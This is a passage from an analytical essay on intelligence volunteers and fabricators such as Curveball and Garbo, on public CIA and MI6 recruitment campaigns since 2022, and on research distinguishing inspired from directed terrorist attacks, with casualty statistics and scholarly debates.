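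There were no mobile weapons plants. The WMD Commission (2005), the presidential inquiry, concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found that they were wrong about biological weapons mainly because they relied on Curveball. It criticised the DIA for not even trying to validate his reports and called the analysts "unduly wedded" to him (findings reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, 2005).

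The CIA also looked into whether the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had sent him. According to the commission's report, quoted in the New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*, the agency found no evidence that this group or any other organisation was directing him. A test designed only to detect a dangle might therefore have cleared him.

The Bush administration had other arguments for invading Iraq and might well have invaded without Curveball. But he supplied most of the evidence for one of its most alarming public claims.

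### Juan Pujol's imaginary agents

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, wanted to spy for Britain. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the British in Madrid and Lisbon turned him away three times in 1941. He then offered to spy for the Germans, posing as a fanatically pro-Nazi Spanish official about to travel to London. Thames & Hudson's *Garbo MI5's most extraordinary double agent* reports that the Germans also rejected him at first. He persisted, and they gave him cash, secret ink and instructions to get to Britain.

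Pujol went to Lisbon instead. In July 1941 he told the Germans that he had reached Britain, and he began sending them reports from a network of invented agents. He compiled the reports from a guidebook to England, reference books and magazines from the library. He had never visited Britain, and in one report he wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. The Germans apparently didn't notice the mistake.

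For about nine months, nobody controlled Pujol's fabrications. The British brought him to London in April 1942, gave him the code name Garbo and took over the deception. He and his MI5 handler, Tomás Harris, expanded his network of imaginary agents to 27 and wrote the Germans 315 letters, totaling about 630,000 words. German intelligence officers in Spain received so much material from Garbo that they stopped trying to get other agents into Britain.

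On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, Garbo reported that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais. The Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions there throughout July and August. Other double agents supported the story and Hitler had long expected an attack in that area, so Garbo does not deserve all the credit.

### Victor Hamilton and William Kampiles

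Unlike Curveball and Pujol, Victor Hamilton and William Kampiles had worked with real secrets. Both had left their jobs before they approached the Soviets, but Hamilton still had his memory and Kampiles had a manual. Herbig and Wiskoff note that some American spies who had no security clearance when they spied had held one earlier, and relied on what they remembered or on documents they had saved.

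Hamilton had deciphered Arabic codes and diplomatic messages for the National Security Agency, which dismissed him on medical grounds in 1959. According to The Seattle Times' *Lifting Russia's Veil In Search Of Americans* (1992), he defected in 1962 to the Soviet Union, where doctors diagnosed him as a paranoid schizophrenic and committed him to psychiatric hospitals. In public, the Soviets presented him as an expert on the Middle East who was "outraged" by American policy there. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Moscow Reports Defection of U.S. Intelligence Expert on Mid East* summarises that announcement, which appeared in the newspaper *Izvestia*.

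His doctors said the KGB had spent 20 years trying to get secrets out of him. In May 1992 the Ark Project, a group searching for missing Americans, found him in a psychiatric prison about 40 miles south of Moscow, where he shared a dark room with five other men. When a visitor told him his wife still loved him, he insisted she was dead.

It is uncertain how ill Hamilton was when he arrived. A doctor who had treated him in 1962 told the Ark Project that he "wasn't really sick", and raoul-wallenberg.eu's *Somebody's Swede* attributes his paranoia to years of confinement, isolation and interrogation. Soviet authorities also put healthy dissidents in psychiatric hospitals, so their diagnosis is weak evidence. His earlier dismissal suggests he already had some mental problems, but even if he was delusional, he could have known which Arab codes the Americans were reading. The KGB would have had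 difficulty separating his memories from his delusions, and two decades of questioning suggest it never found a good way to do so.

Kampiles was a junior watch officer at the CIA, where he monitored incoming reports. According to ClearanceJobs, he was bored with the work and frustrated that he could not become an operations officer. He resigned in November 1977, after eight months, and used his coat to smuggle out a top secret manual for the KH-11 spy satellite. In February 1978 he went to the Soviet embassy in Athens. He later claimed he had wandered into a party there by accident.

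*United States v. Kampiles* (Cummings, 1979), the appeal court's ruling, describes what Kampiles told Michael Zavali, the Soviet officer he met in Athens. Kampiles said he still worked for the CIA and could bring more documents, in return for $10,000 and his expenses for each trip. Zavali asked for secrets about missiles and bombers and for the names of CIA agents abroad. Kampiles could not get any of this. He planned to tell Zavali at their next meeting that he was training for a new job and had only limited access for the time being.

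This made him a self-promoter, but the manual was real, and the Soviets bought it for $3,000. According to *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, a November 1978 news report, the Soviets had assumed that the KH-11 did not take photographs, so for more than a year they had not hidden sensitive weapons when it passed overhead.

Kampiles then exposed himself by writing to George Joannides, a CIA employee he knew, to explain how he had fooled the Soviets into taking him for a willing source. Both sides at his trial agreed that he hoped this would persuade the CIA to hire him as a double agent. He didn't mention the manual in the letter, but he did say that Zavali had promised him a lot of money. The CIA paid for him to come to Washington, where, on the second day of interviews, he admitted selling the manual. A judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, and he served about 18.

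A press report in the CIA's files indicates that the FBI already suspected the Soviets had learned about the satellite but did not know how. The CIA apparently noticed that the manual was missing only when the FBI asked about it. Without the letter, Kampiles might well have escaped.

### The paper mills and false confirmation

In the early Cold War, American intelligence struggled to get agents into Eastern Europe, and groups of exiles offered to help. Some of these groups were paper mills, businesses that produced invented or embellished reports and often sold them to several services. *Early Cold War intelligence paper mills* (2024) examines one such group, the Association of Hungarian Veterans. The group began with some good sources but lost most of them. Communist security services also penetrated it, which shows that a paper mill could become a channel for an adversary.

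There was plenty of money for such groups. After the Korean War broke out in 1950, the CIA expanded and recruited agents by the hundred. A CIA history quotes Gordon Stewart, who ran the agency's secret intelligence collection from Karlsruhe, as recalling that it ended up with "too much money and too many people".

When several services buy from the same source, their reports seem to confirm one another. Suppose analysts think a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and a source is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 63 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 96. But if three services all heard the claim from the same man, the chance is still 63 per cent. If he would have told the same story whether or not it was true, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

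American agencies tried to prevent this by keeping a shared list of sources. The CIA's *Interagency Source Registry* (1957) shows that a joint committee approved the idea in July 1952, but the agencies were still revising the procedures in April 1957. Under the 1957 draft, each agency would submit its sources' dates and places of birth to a CIA-run register. If two agencies submitted the same details, the register would alert both. The CIA could also issue a "burn" report denouncing a fabricator to other American agencies and friendly foreign services.

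The draft still allowed an agency to use someone whom another agency had identified as a fabricator, once it had reviewed the evidence against him. The draft dropped a useful 1953 proposal that agencies list every report from a discredited source. Without such a list, analysts may keep relying on a source's fabricated reports long after he has been discredited.

The register would probably not have exposed Curveball, because the Americans never ran him themselves. His claims passed through three agencies in two countries, but he was the only source for all of them. Garbo's imaginary agents also made one source look like several to the Germans. A report from Glasgow might seem to support one from Southampton, but Pujol and Harris had written both.

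### Why services keep using fabricators

Buyers tend to reward information they want or expect to hear. When the Germans became curious about the Isle of Wight, Pujol and Harris sent an imaginary agent there and described his dangerous journey in great detail. Harris thought the story read like a spy novel, but the Germans believed it and thought more highly of the agent afterwards. Curveball's reports also supported what the American analysts already assumed about Iraq's weapons.

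Judging a source by whether his information fits other material makes this problem worse. Prados attributes this approach to the DIA and suggests that WINPAC took a similar one. A competent fabricator will usually pass such a test because he can start from public facts, as Pujol did with his guidebook.

A service also becomes reluctant to drop a source once it has used him. WINPAC had relied on Curveball for the October 2002 estimate, so admitting he was unreliable would have meant admitting its own work was wrong. In May 2003 the CIA and the DIA announced that investigators had found mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq, but State Department analysts objected within days and were right. Carnegie Endowment (2005) cites the commission's finding that in late 2003 the CIA still did not want to call Curveball a fabricator, because of how that would look to its own leaders and officials elsewhere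 in Washington. The official notice withdrawing him as a source did not go out until June 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

The Germans still trusted Garbo after one of his major predictions failed. He had predicted an attack on the Pas de Calais that never came, yet on 29 July 1944, seven weeks after the prediction, the Germans told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

### The cost of accepting volunteers

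If most volunteers have nothing to offer, even a good test will let many of them through. Suppose ten out of 100 volunteers have real secrets, and a test passes 80 per cent of these but 10 per cent of the other 90. The service will accept eight useful volunteers and nine useless ones.

The harm such a volunteer does depends mainly on what the service does next. The Soviets lost little by accepting Kampiles, even though he lied about his job, because they paid a modest sum and received a genuine manual. The Germans and the Americans lost far more because they based military plans and public claims on reports they had not been able to check. The Germans also gave up their best chance of checking Garbo when they stopped trying to send other agents to Britain.

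Agencies that refuse volunteers can lose good spies, as the CIA nearly lost Adolf Tolkachev. The Irish Times' *D-Day landings put at risk by double agent’s homesick wife* notes that Pujol was one of the few double agents who had volunteered to work for MI5. Fifteen months passed between his first approach to the British and his arrival in London, and they got him only because he kept trying. Hearing him out in January 1941 would have carried little risk, provided they checked what he told them before acting on it.

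## Public invitations to volunteer secrets

Adolf Tolkachev and Juan Pujol had to keep offering their help until somebody accepted it. Since 2022 the CIA has publicly invited would-be volunteers to get in touch. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, opened an online portal for them in September 2025.

### Campaigns since 2022

The CIA began publicly inviting Russians to volunteer secrets about two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CBS News' *CIA reaches out to Russians opposed to war in Ukraine* reports that the agency posted written instructions in Russian on several of its social media accounts. A year later, the CIA (2023) opened a channel on Telegram, a messaging app popular in Russia, and published a video there. According to Taipei Times (2023), the video showed an apparently troubled bureaucrat and an apparently troubled woman with a child, and suggested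 that a patriotic Russian could give information to the Americans.

| Date | Service | Language | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | CIA | Russian | Russians opposed to the war |
| May 2023 | CIA | Russian | People in intelligence, diplomacy, science and technology, among others |
| January 2024 | CIA | Russian | Military officers |
| October 2024 | CIA | Mandarin, Korean, Farsi | People in China, North Korea and Iran |
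| May 2025 | CIA | Mandarin | Communist Party officials |
| September 2025 | MI6 | English (launch speech) | Russians first, then anyone with relevant secrets |
| February 2026 | CIA | Mandarin | Mid-level military officers |
| February 2026 | CIA | Farsi | Iranians |
| October 2026 | CIA | Spanish | Cubans |

The CIA's Chinese-language material has become more elaborate. In October 2024 the CIA (2024) gave Mandarin speakers only text and graphics, explaining that people around the world were already trying to reach it and needed to know how to do so safely. The two videos of May 2025 told stories. In one, described in TIME's *CIA Videos Seek to Recruit CCP Spies*, a senior official has seen the party cast aside his superiors and fears for his family. In the other, a junior official realizes that his work makes his superior's life more comfortable but not his own. In the February 2026 video,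 according to CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*, a fictional officer sees political loyalists with no military credentials replace qualified men.

The CIA seems to time its appeals deliberately. L'Orient Today's *CIA makes new push to recruit Chinese military officers as informants* notes that the officer's story appeared weeks after China's defence ministry put Zhang Youxia, one of the country's most senior generals, under investigation. The Algemeiner's *CIA Launches Fresh Social Media Push to Recruit Iranians* (2026) reports that the new Farsi instructions came out two days before talks on Iran's nuclear programme, during a large American military build-up nearby. On 23 October 2026, while the American administration was openly hinting at military intervention in Cuba, Secretary of State Marco Rubio publicly urged Cubans to form a discreet partnership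 with the CIA. The agency then posted a video in Spanish.

This timing makes sense if Wilder is right that people tend to spy when they are in a crisis. A purge or the threat of war can put thousands of officials in crisis at once, and an advertisement can reach many of them in the same week, whereas a recruiter has to discover each person's troubles separately.

MI6 followed the American example with a portal called Silent Courier, which its departing chief, Richard Moore, announced in Istanbul on 19 September 2025. Moore (2025), in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*, appealed first to Russians and then to anyone with sensitive information about terrorism or hostile intelligence activity. He said that many of MI6's best and most motivated agents had been volunteers. The KGB's Boris Solomatin and Victor Cherkashin said much the same of their own agents, but none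 of the three gave figures.

### Why services advertise

An intelligence officer in Beijing or Tehran can meet very few people with secrets, and the local security service may be watching those meetings. L'Orient Today cites reports that China killed or imprisoned numerous American sources between 2010 and 2012, crippling the CIA's network there. An advertisement can reach officials whom the CIA doesn't know about and whom its officers would never meet.

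It also lets people select themselves. Like John Walker, someone watching a CIA video knows better than any officer what he could supply and whether he wants to. If he has no secrets or doesn't want to betray them, he can ignore the video, and the agency does not have to assess him. An expert quoted by Denver7 argued that one reply from a well-connected person in Russia or China would justify the expense, because videos cost so little compared with other ways of finding sources in such countries.

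The third attraction is a safer first contact. The FBI has caught many would-be spies by watching embassies and their telephone lines, and a volunteer who writes online can avoid both. But the CIA's video encouraged Cubans to visit an official American installation in person if they could safely travel to one, and to write only if they couldn't, according to The New Indian Express' *Rubio publicly urges Cubans to work with CIA, but warns 'be discreet'* (2026). The agency probably prefers walk-ins because an officer can question them and look at their papers straight away.

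Sending the first message safely does little to protect later contact, which may have to continue for years. One analyst quoted in My Central Oregon's *CIA makes recruiting push for spies in China* (2025) said that Chinese surveillance makes it very hard to stay in touch with a source. Advertising may therefore help most with people who have one important thing to tell.

### Claims of success

Officials have mostly reported view counts. The Hill's *CIA calls Russian war in Ukraine a prime opportunity for recruiting spies* quotes William Burns, then the CIA's director, saying in July 2023 that the first Telegram video had 2.5 million views in a week. But RUSI's *Poking the Bear*, an article about the next Russian video, cites a CIA spokesperson who put the total for the 2022 and 2023 campaigns at more than 2.1 million. That total should be clearly higher than Burns's figure because it covers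 more material and a longer period, but the two officials may have counted different platforms.

The view counts for the CIA's Mandarin videos and Farsi instructions are weak evidence of who viewed them. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the two Mandarin videos had more than five million views on YouTube and X in their first day. China blocks both sites. Some officials there can get around the block, and the CIA says it is confident that its videos reach the intended audience, but journalists and curious people elsewhere must account for many of the views. Klepper (2026), in *CIA's social media guide to evading Iranian internet restrictions*, likewise reports millions of views for the Farsi instructions, which had attracted news coverage around the world.

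Officials have said very little about whether these invitations have produced sources. In its 2024 announcement, the CIA called its efforts in Russia successful. In a 2026 Reuters report carried by L'Orient Today, an unnamed CIA official said earlier videos had "inspired new sources" but gave no details.

Outsiders can't check these statements, and the CIA would have reason to make them even if they were false. A claim that Chinese officials are writing in may encourage others to do so and make Beijing suspect loyal people. Even if the claims are true, the agency can't give examples without endangering its sources. Moore said that most of MI6's most important agents would remain unnamed in public.

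The services' behaviour is slightly better evidence. The CIA has used the method repeatedly for more than four years, in at least five languages, and MI6 has copied it. They would probably have stopped if nobody useful had replied. However, the method is so cheap that one or two good sources could justify it, so its continued use doesn't show that it produces many.

Public reaction is a poor guide too. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) found that many Chinese people thought the videos unappealing, even though the videos dealt with common anxieties about one-party rule. But an official who was tempted would be unlikely to say so online.

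### Sorting the replies

An advertisement that reaches millions of people will draw replies from many people with nothing to offer. Suppose a million people see one, and 1,000 of them have valuable secrets. If 1 per cent of those 1,000 people reply, and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else does, the service will receive ten useful messages and 999 useless ones.

An agency can discard most of the useless messages by asking about access. The CIA's Spanish instructions, for example, tell people to state their job and level of access. If such questions remove 95 per cent of the useless messages and none of the useful ones, about 50 useless messages will remain alongside the ten useful ones. Honest people with no access are the easiest to screen out, so a high proportion of those 50 will come from fabricators and from dangles whom a hostile service has told what to write.

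Answering a dangle, or false volunteer, online is less dangerous than meeting one, because he doesn't learn who any of the service's officers are. A service can therefore answer doubtful people it would once have ignored, as the CIA at first ignored Tolkachev. The risk may rise once the service has to pay them, meet them or act on what they report. But false volunteers have also become easier to send. The KGB had to prepare and supervise each man it used, while a security service can now write to a portal under as many names as it likes. CIA staff have to read these messages even if they believe none of them.

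### Warnings and imitation websites

The governments whose officials the CIA wants to reach have tried to frighten or embarrass anyone who might reply. When the first Telegram video appeared, Vladimir Putin's spokesman said he was convinced that Russia's special services were monitoring the channel, and the foreign ministry called it a convenient way to track applicants. A CNN opinion article (2023) pointed out that the CIA had taken precautions against this. The Russian statements could frighten officials even if they were untrue, because a nervous official can't tell whether anyone is watching him.

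China promised to crack down on what it called infiltration and sabotage by hostile foreign forces. Cuba's deputy foreign minister mocked the CIA, writing that it must be desperate if it had to sell its services "like a tube of toothpaste".

A security service can also pose as the recipient. Deccan Herald's *CIA expands online recruitment of informants to China, Iran, North Korea* reproduces a CIA post from October 2024 telling readers to be wary of accounts that claim to represent the agency. In March 2025 the cybersecurity company Silent Push described websites that imitated those of the CIA and of organisations helping Russians who opposed the war. The sites collected visitors' personal details, and the company thought Russian intelligence, or someone with the same aims, had built them.

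Such a site serves the same purpose as the undercover agents who dealt with Randy Jeffries, Nathan Laatsch and Jonathan Toebbe. The FBI had to learn of each man's offer first, but an imitation website needs no tip because would-be volunteers identify themselves. It can also deter volunteers without fooling many of them. Cautious Russians who know that some of the CIA's supposed addresses are false may not write to the real one either, and cautious people are the most likely to survive as spies.

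Toebbe asked for a signal at an embassy as proof before he delivered any more secrets. But a Russian filling in a form may give his name and job before he thinks to ask for proof.

### Hiring disposable agents

Russia and Iran also find helpers online, but often for work that doesn't require access to secrets. Dylan Earl, a young English drug dealer, arranged a March 2024 arson attack on an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He had been exchanging messages on Telegram with an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and he seems to have contacted it first. He found the men who set the fire through an accomplice. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

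Iran's helpers in Israel have often started with minor tasks. In October 2024 the Israeli authorities announced the arrest of Vladislav Victorson, who they said had met his Iranian contact through social media. They alleged that he first sprayed graffiti, then burned cars and eventually agreed to kill someone. Each task tested whether he would accept the next, so his contact didn't need to know much about him at the start.

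A CIA video is useful only if it reaches one of the few people with access to secrets, whereas these hirers need only someone who can burn a car, which nearly anyone can do. The CIA and MI6 need their sources to stay in place, so they have good reason to protect them. Moore promised that MI6 would do everything in its power to keep volunteers safe. The Swedish researchers found that people who hire disposable agents don't care whether the helper is caught. He has usually met nobody he could identify, and they can replace him.

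China accuses other countries of similar hiring. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026) reports a warning from the Ministry of State Security that foreign services pay people they find online to take photographs at military and technology exhibitions. The ministry says details such as the seams and rivets on an aircraft's body can reveal how well a country makes stealth materials. *Global Times* is a state newspaper and the ministry has an interest in making people wary of foreigners, but the method is plausible because the photographer needs only a ticket and may never learn whom he is working for.

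### Volunteers or recruits

An official who writes to the CIA after watching a video is a volunteer, because nobody approached him individually. The services speak of both volunteering and recruitment. Moore spoke of volunteers, while the UK government's *New dark web portal launched to recruit spies to support UK security*, issued the same day, describes the portal as a way to recruit agents.

The Chinese videos of 2025 do part of a recruiter's job by giving viewers reasons to make contact. The Russian instructions of 2022 were useful mainly to people who had already decided to do so. In Good Morning America's account, the videos show two officials who have seen colleagues disappear. One concludes that he needs a backup plan, and both then contact the CIA. An officer developing a recruit might spend months leading him to the same conclusion. He would also follow the old Office of Strategic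 Services advice to let the recruit make the proposal, which is what the videos invite the viewer to do. But an officer can adapt his approach to one man's troubles and see how he reacts, while the makers of a video have to guess what troubles thousands of strangers. The viewer also still has to take the first step alone.

Unlike a public invitation to volunteer secrets, a spy service's job advertisement hides its purpose. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using online job platforms to find people with access to sensitive information, according to KVIA's *Chinese spies using online job platforms to recruit* (2026). Nine days later, The Star's *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials* (2026) reported that the FBI had shut down sites aimed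 at Americans with security clearances. Someone who answers what looks like an ordinary consulting advertisement has offered only to work. If his employer later asks him for secrets, he is a recruit even though he sent the first message, because the request to spy came from the service.

Whether someone is a volunteer or a recruit therefore depends on what he knew he was offering as well as on who wrote first. Earl counts as a volunteer if he wrote to the Wagner account knowing what it was. The men who set the fire were recruits, like the friend and relatives whom Walker brought into his ring. Victorson was a recruit if his Iranian contact singled him out. If the ministry's account is right, some of the Chinese photographers did not know they were helping an intelligence service, so they may have been neither volunteers nor recruits in the usual sense.

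Advertising will also make counts of volunteers harder to compare over time. If a service switches from approaching people to making videos, the share of volunteers among its spies will rise even if nobody has become more willing to spy. Most of the 120 volunteers in Herbig's study acted before any service was advertising on social media, and many had trouble finding someone to accept their offer.

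## Attacks inspired by a cause and attacks directed by an organisation

A would-be spy has to find someone to take his secrets, even if only by answering an advertisement, but a person who wants to commit violence for a cause can read an organisation's propaganda and act on it without contacting anybody. The organisation may first learn of him from the news. Research on terrorism therefore covers a kind of volunteer who hardly appears in studies of espionage.

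In an inspired attack, the attackers share a group's cause but received no orders or help from it. A directed attack is one that an organisation ordered, planned or supported. Many researchers also distinguish guided attacks, in which an organiser coaches an attacker online but has not trained him and usually has not met him.

### How researchers sort the cases

Much of the recent data concerns jihadists in Europe and North America, especially supporters of the Islamic State (IS), which declared a caliphate in Syria and Iraq in June 2014. Orton (2017), in *Foreign Terrorist Attacks by the Islamic State, 2002-2016*, places the group's foreign attacks along a spectrum. It runs from attacks that IS leaders thought of and paid for, while staying in touch with operatives they had trained, to attacks by people who acted wholly alone after hearing the group's appeals. Orton argues that guided attacks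 are not the work of loners, since somebody in IS was helping even if the attacker was alone when he struck.

Hegghammer and Nesser (2015), in *Assessing the Islamic State's Commitment to Attacking the West*, distinguish six types of link between an attacker and an organisation, from orders by its leaders to sympathy without contact. Vridar's *Alternative view what ISIS is not planning for Europe* (2016), a blog post about their scheme, gives two examples. Roshonara Choudhry stabbed a British MP in 2010 after watching lectures by Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher with whom she had no contact. Nidal Hasan, who attacked the American army base at Fort Hood, had exchanged emails with al-Awlaki, but they did not discuss operations. That contact puts Hasan in a different category from Choudhry, although neither had orders.

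Other studies use broader categories. In *Jihadist Attacks in the West*, Vidino and Marone (2022) count an attacker as having an "operational connection" if the attacker belonged to a jihadist organisation or communicated regularly with a member, including about operations. The category therefore includes both trained members and coached strangers. Of the 141 attackers in the study, 36 had a known connection of this kind.

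An attacker's declaration of allegiance is weak evidence of contact with an organisation. Of the 141 attackers, 65 had pledged allegiance to a jihadist organisation, but at least 29 of those 65 had no known operational connection. A claim of responsibility is also weak evidence, because an organisation can claim an attack it had nothing to do with.

Guided attacks are the hardest to classify because the evidence is usually private messages, which investigators may find late or never. Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, found 38 well-documented plots with some link to IS between 2014 and November 2016, and judged that 19 involved online instruction. But in several of these, they describe the instruction as only likely or possible. A stricter researcher could classify those cases as inspired without disputing any of the facts.

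### Louis Beam and leaderless resistance

Some movements have chosen to do without direction. The best-known advocate of this approach is Louis Beam, an American Klansman and later neo-Nazi, who set out the idea of leaderless resistance in a 1992 essay. According to ADL's *Louis Beam*, he encouraged small underground cells united by ideology rather than a formal organisation.

Beam argues that hierarchies are vulnerable to informers. Someone near the top knows the people below him, so one arrest or one traitor there can expose the whole movement. If cells have no common command and never communicate, a captured member can betray only his own cell. Spies who hide their names from their handlers get similar protection.

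The cells still need a way to act towards the same end. Fair Observer explains that Beam relied on imitation, expecting people to see an attack in the news, recognise its purpose and carry out their own. The movement therefore has nobody who can correct a mistake or call a halt. PONARS Eurasia's *The Boston Bombings* points out that Beam's idea was a deliberate strategy, so a lone attacker is not necessarily practising leaderless resistance. He may be acting alone because he has nobody to join.

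Critics argue that movements give up a command structure out of weakness, and the history supports them. Kaplan (1997), in *'Leaderless Resistance'*, traces the method to before Beam, to the National Socialist Liberation Front, an American neo-Nazi group of the early 1970s led by Joseph Tommasi. Garfinkel, in *Leaderless resistance today*, describes Beam's version as a way for white nationalists to keep fighting the American government against overwhelming odds. A movement that could protect its command structure would have much less reason to give it up.

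Leaderless resistance has also done little to bring about the revolution its white nationalist advocates wanted. Timothy McVeigh's bombing in Oklahoma City killed 168 people in 1995, but no uprising followed. Kaplan discusses whether McVeigh was practising leaderless resistance or trying to set off a mass mobilisation, but the attack failed politically either way. Weak movements usually fail whatever strategy they choose, so their failures don't prove that a hierarchy would have served them better. Garfinkel notes that the violent fringe of the animal rights and environmental movements adopted the method too. Scattered attacks may be better suited to making one business costly to run than to replacing a government.

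### Sageman and Hoffman's dispute

In 2008 two terrorism scholars argued publicly over whether jihadism had become leaderless. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, had written in his book *Leaderless Jihad* that the threat had moved from al-Qaeda's commanders to many informal local groups. He described them as "bunches of guys", often friends or classmates, who radicalised together and planned their own attacks.

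Hoffman (2008), in *The Myth of Grass-Roots Terrorism*, replied that Sageman had mistaken one part of the threat for the whole. He cited an American intelligence estimate from July 2007 that al-Qaeda had a haven in Pakistan's tribal areas and was still planning major attacks. He also quoted the head of MI5, who said in 2006 that her service knew of nearly 30 plots, often linked to al-Qaeda in Pakistan. In his view, some of Britain's apparently home-grown terrorists came from al-Qaeda's long effort to find and train recruits there.

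Sageman answered that his book had described al-Qaeda's core as contained rather than dead, and self-starters as the main threat but not the only one. He accused Hoffman of relying on political statements and summaries when trial transcripts from eight countries showed groups of friends organising themselves. Hoffman replied that Sageman had not published the data behind his 500-plus profiles. He added that evidence had kept emerging that al-Qaeda directed the London bombings of July 2005 and the plot against transatlantic airliners that the authorities stopped in August 2006.

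Hoffman and Sageman disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Hoffman accepted that local groups were a critical part of the network, and Sageman wanted the authorities to capture or eliminate al-Qaeda's core. They disagreed mainly about whether the local groups or the core deserved more attention, and funding depended on the answer. *A Not Very Private Feud Over Terrorism* (2008), a New York Times article, explains that if the main task was to fight al-Qaeda's leaders abroad, resources should keep going to the CIA and the military. It quotes the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, who sided with Hoffman: "Leaderless things don't produce big outcomes."

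Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed*, doubted Sageman's claim that the internet was transforming how terrorists interact. Vidino and Marone later found that 62 of the 141 attackers they studied (44 per cent) had a known connection to a local network of people they could meet in person, which gives Tucker some support. Sageman's emphasis on groups of friends holds up better than his emphasis on the internet.

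Attacks linked to IS soon tested both men's views. In September 2014 its spokesman called on sympathisers in the West to attack without asking anyone's advice, though its magazine treated this as second best to joining the caliphate. Hegghammer and Nesser, whose data ended in June 2015, found many plots by sympathisers and no sign that IS was centrally directing operations in the West. They still urged vigilance because of its resources. In November 2015, a team sent by IS killed 130 people in Paris.

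### Numbers, deaths and completed attacks

Vidino and Marone counted 118 jihadist attacks in Europe and North America between June 2014 and September 2022, excluding plots the authorities stopped. The attacks killed 487 people. More than half killed nobody except, in some cases, the attacker. Nine attacks accounted for 373 of the deaths, and the table sorts those nine by what investigators have made public about the attackers' links.

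| Known link to an organisation | Attacks, with deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Trained or sent the attackers | Paris, November 2015 (130); Brussels, 2016 (32); *Charlie Hebdo*, 2015 (12) | 174 |
| No known contact about the attack | Nice, 2016 (86); Orlando, 2016 (49); San Bernardino, 2015 (14) | 149 |
| Contact suspected or its role unclear | Manchester, 2017 (22); Barcelona and Cambrils, 2017 (16); Berlin, 2016 (12) | 50 |

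The *Charlie Hebdo* attack is the least certain entry in the first row. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch claimed to have ordered it, but how closely the branch directed the attackers is disputed.

Directed teams carried out the deadliest attack and caused the most deaths in this group, as Hoffman would have expected. But the Nice and Orlando attacks are hard to reconcile with Bergen's remark, since two men with no known help from any organisation together killed 135 people. Those attacks were exceptional, as the 109 attacks outside the table killed about one person each on average, and most attackers in the whole study had no known operational connection.

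Attacks became much less deadly after the caliphate declined. Between June 2014 and May 2017, 50 attacks killed 397 people, nearly eight per attack. The next 68 attacks killed 90 people, or 1.3 per attack. Vidino and Marone suggest this is because fewer IS operatives were involved. Of the 36 attackers connected to IS, 33 struck before 2018.

That can only be part of the explanation. Without the three attacks in the table's first row, the earlier period still has 223 deaths in 47 attacks, or 4.7 per attack, more than three times the later rate. So attacks without known direction seem to have become less deadly too. IS was becoming less appealing as well as losing operatives, and Vidino and Marone also credit better policing.

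Counting only the attacks that took place makes undirected attackers look more dominant than they are. Nesser (2019), in *Military Interventions, Jihadi Networks, Terrorist Entrepreneurs*, calls this a common mistake. Including foiled plots, he counted more jihadist plots in Europe in 2018 than in any year before 2015. Vidino and Marone report that European authorities had foiled several complex plots, while lone attackers carried out every successful attack in the two and a half years before their study ended.

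Suppose the police stop 40 of 100 lone plots and 80 of 100 organised ones. Lone attackers would then carry out 60 of the 80 completed attacks, or three-quarters, although they were behind only half of the plots. The share of lone plots can also be underestimated, because a lone sympathiser who plans an attack and then abandons it may never be noticed.

The latest European figures include foiled plots but don't separate inspired attacks from directed ones. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report* (2026) records 24 jihadist attacks in 2025, nine completed and 15 foiled. The total was the same in 2024, when six were completed. The 2025 attacks killed five people and injured 81.

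The Danube Institute's *Europe's Jihadi Migrants* (2026) attributes 79 per cent of 100 plots between May 2015 and May 2025 to self-starters inspired by IS, and 9 per cent to IS operatives who had travelled to Europe. It covers only the 45 per cent of jihadist plots that involved a migrant, so these percentages may not hold for the rest.

ReliefWeb reports that terrorism of all kinds killed 57 people in the wider West in 2025, an increase of 280 per cent, which implies about 15 deaths in 2024. One or two attacks can greatly change a year's total. The attacks in New Orleans in January, which killed 14 people, and at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December, which killed 15, caused just over half of the 2025 deaths.

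Lone attackers carried out 93 per cent of fatal attacks in the West since 2021, according to the Global Terrorism Index 2026, as quoted by Human Progress. "Lone" refers only to the number of attackers, and someone may have coached a lone attacker. Two people acted together at Bondi Beach, and a pair can be inspired as easily as one person can. The word "linked" also doesn't distinguish inspired attacks from directed ones. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists the New Orleans attacker as IS-linked, although the FBI concluded that he acted alone and was inspired by IS.

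### What an organisation gives up

An undirected volunteer needs almost nothing from an organisation beyond its propaganda. The organisation doesn't have to find, train or pay him, he has no handler to betray, and the police have no messages or meetings to intercept. He may also carry on when the organisation cannot help him. Vidino and Marone counted 20 attacks in 2020, up from eight in 2019, despite the pandemic lockdowns and the loss of the caliphate.

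An organisation can't choose the target of an attacker it has only inspired. ISD found that 30 per cent of the American attacks and plots of 2025 did not single out victims for any characteristic. Attackers also tend to strike what is within reach. Vidino and Marone describe several attacks inside prisons, including one by Bilal Taghi, who had tried to travel to Syria and attacked two guards in a French jail in 2016. An organisation that wanted a certain person killed or building destroyed could wait indefinitely for a volunteer who wanted the same thing and could get near the target.

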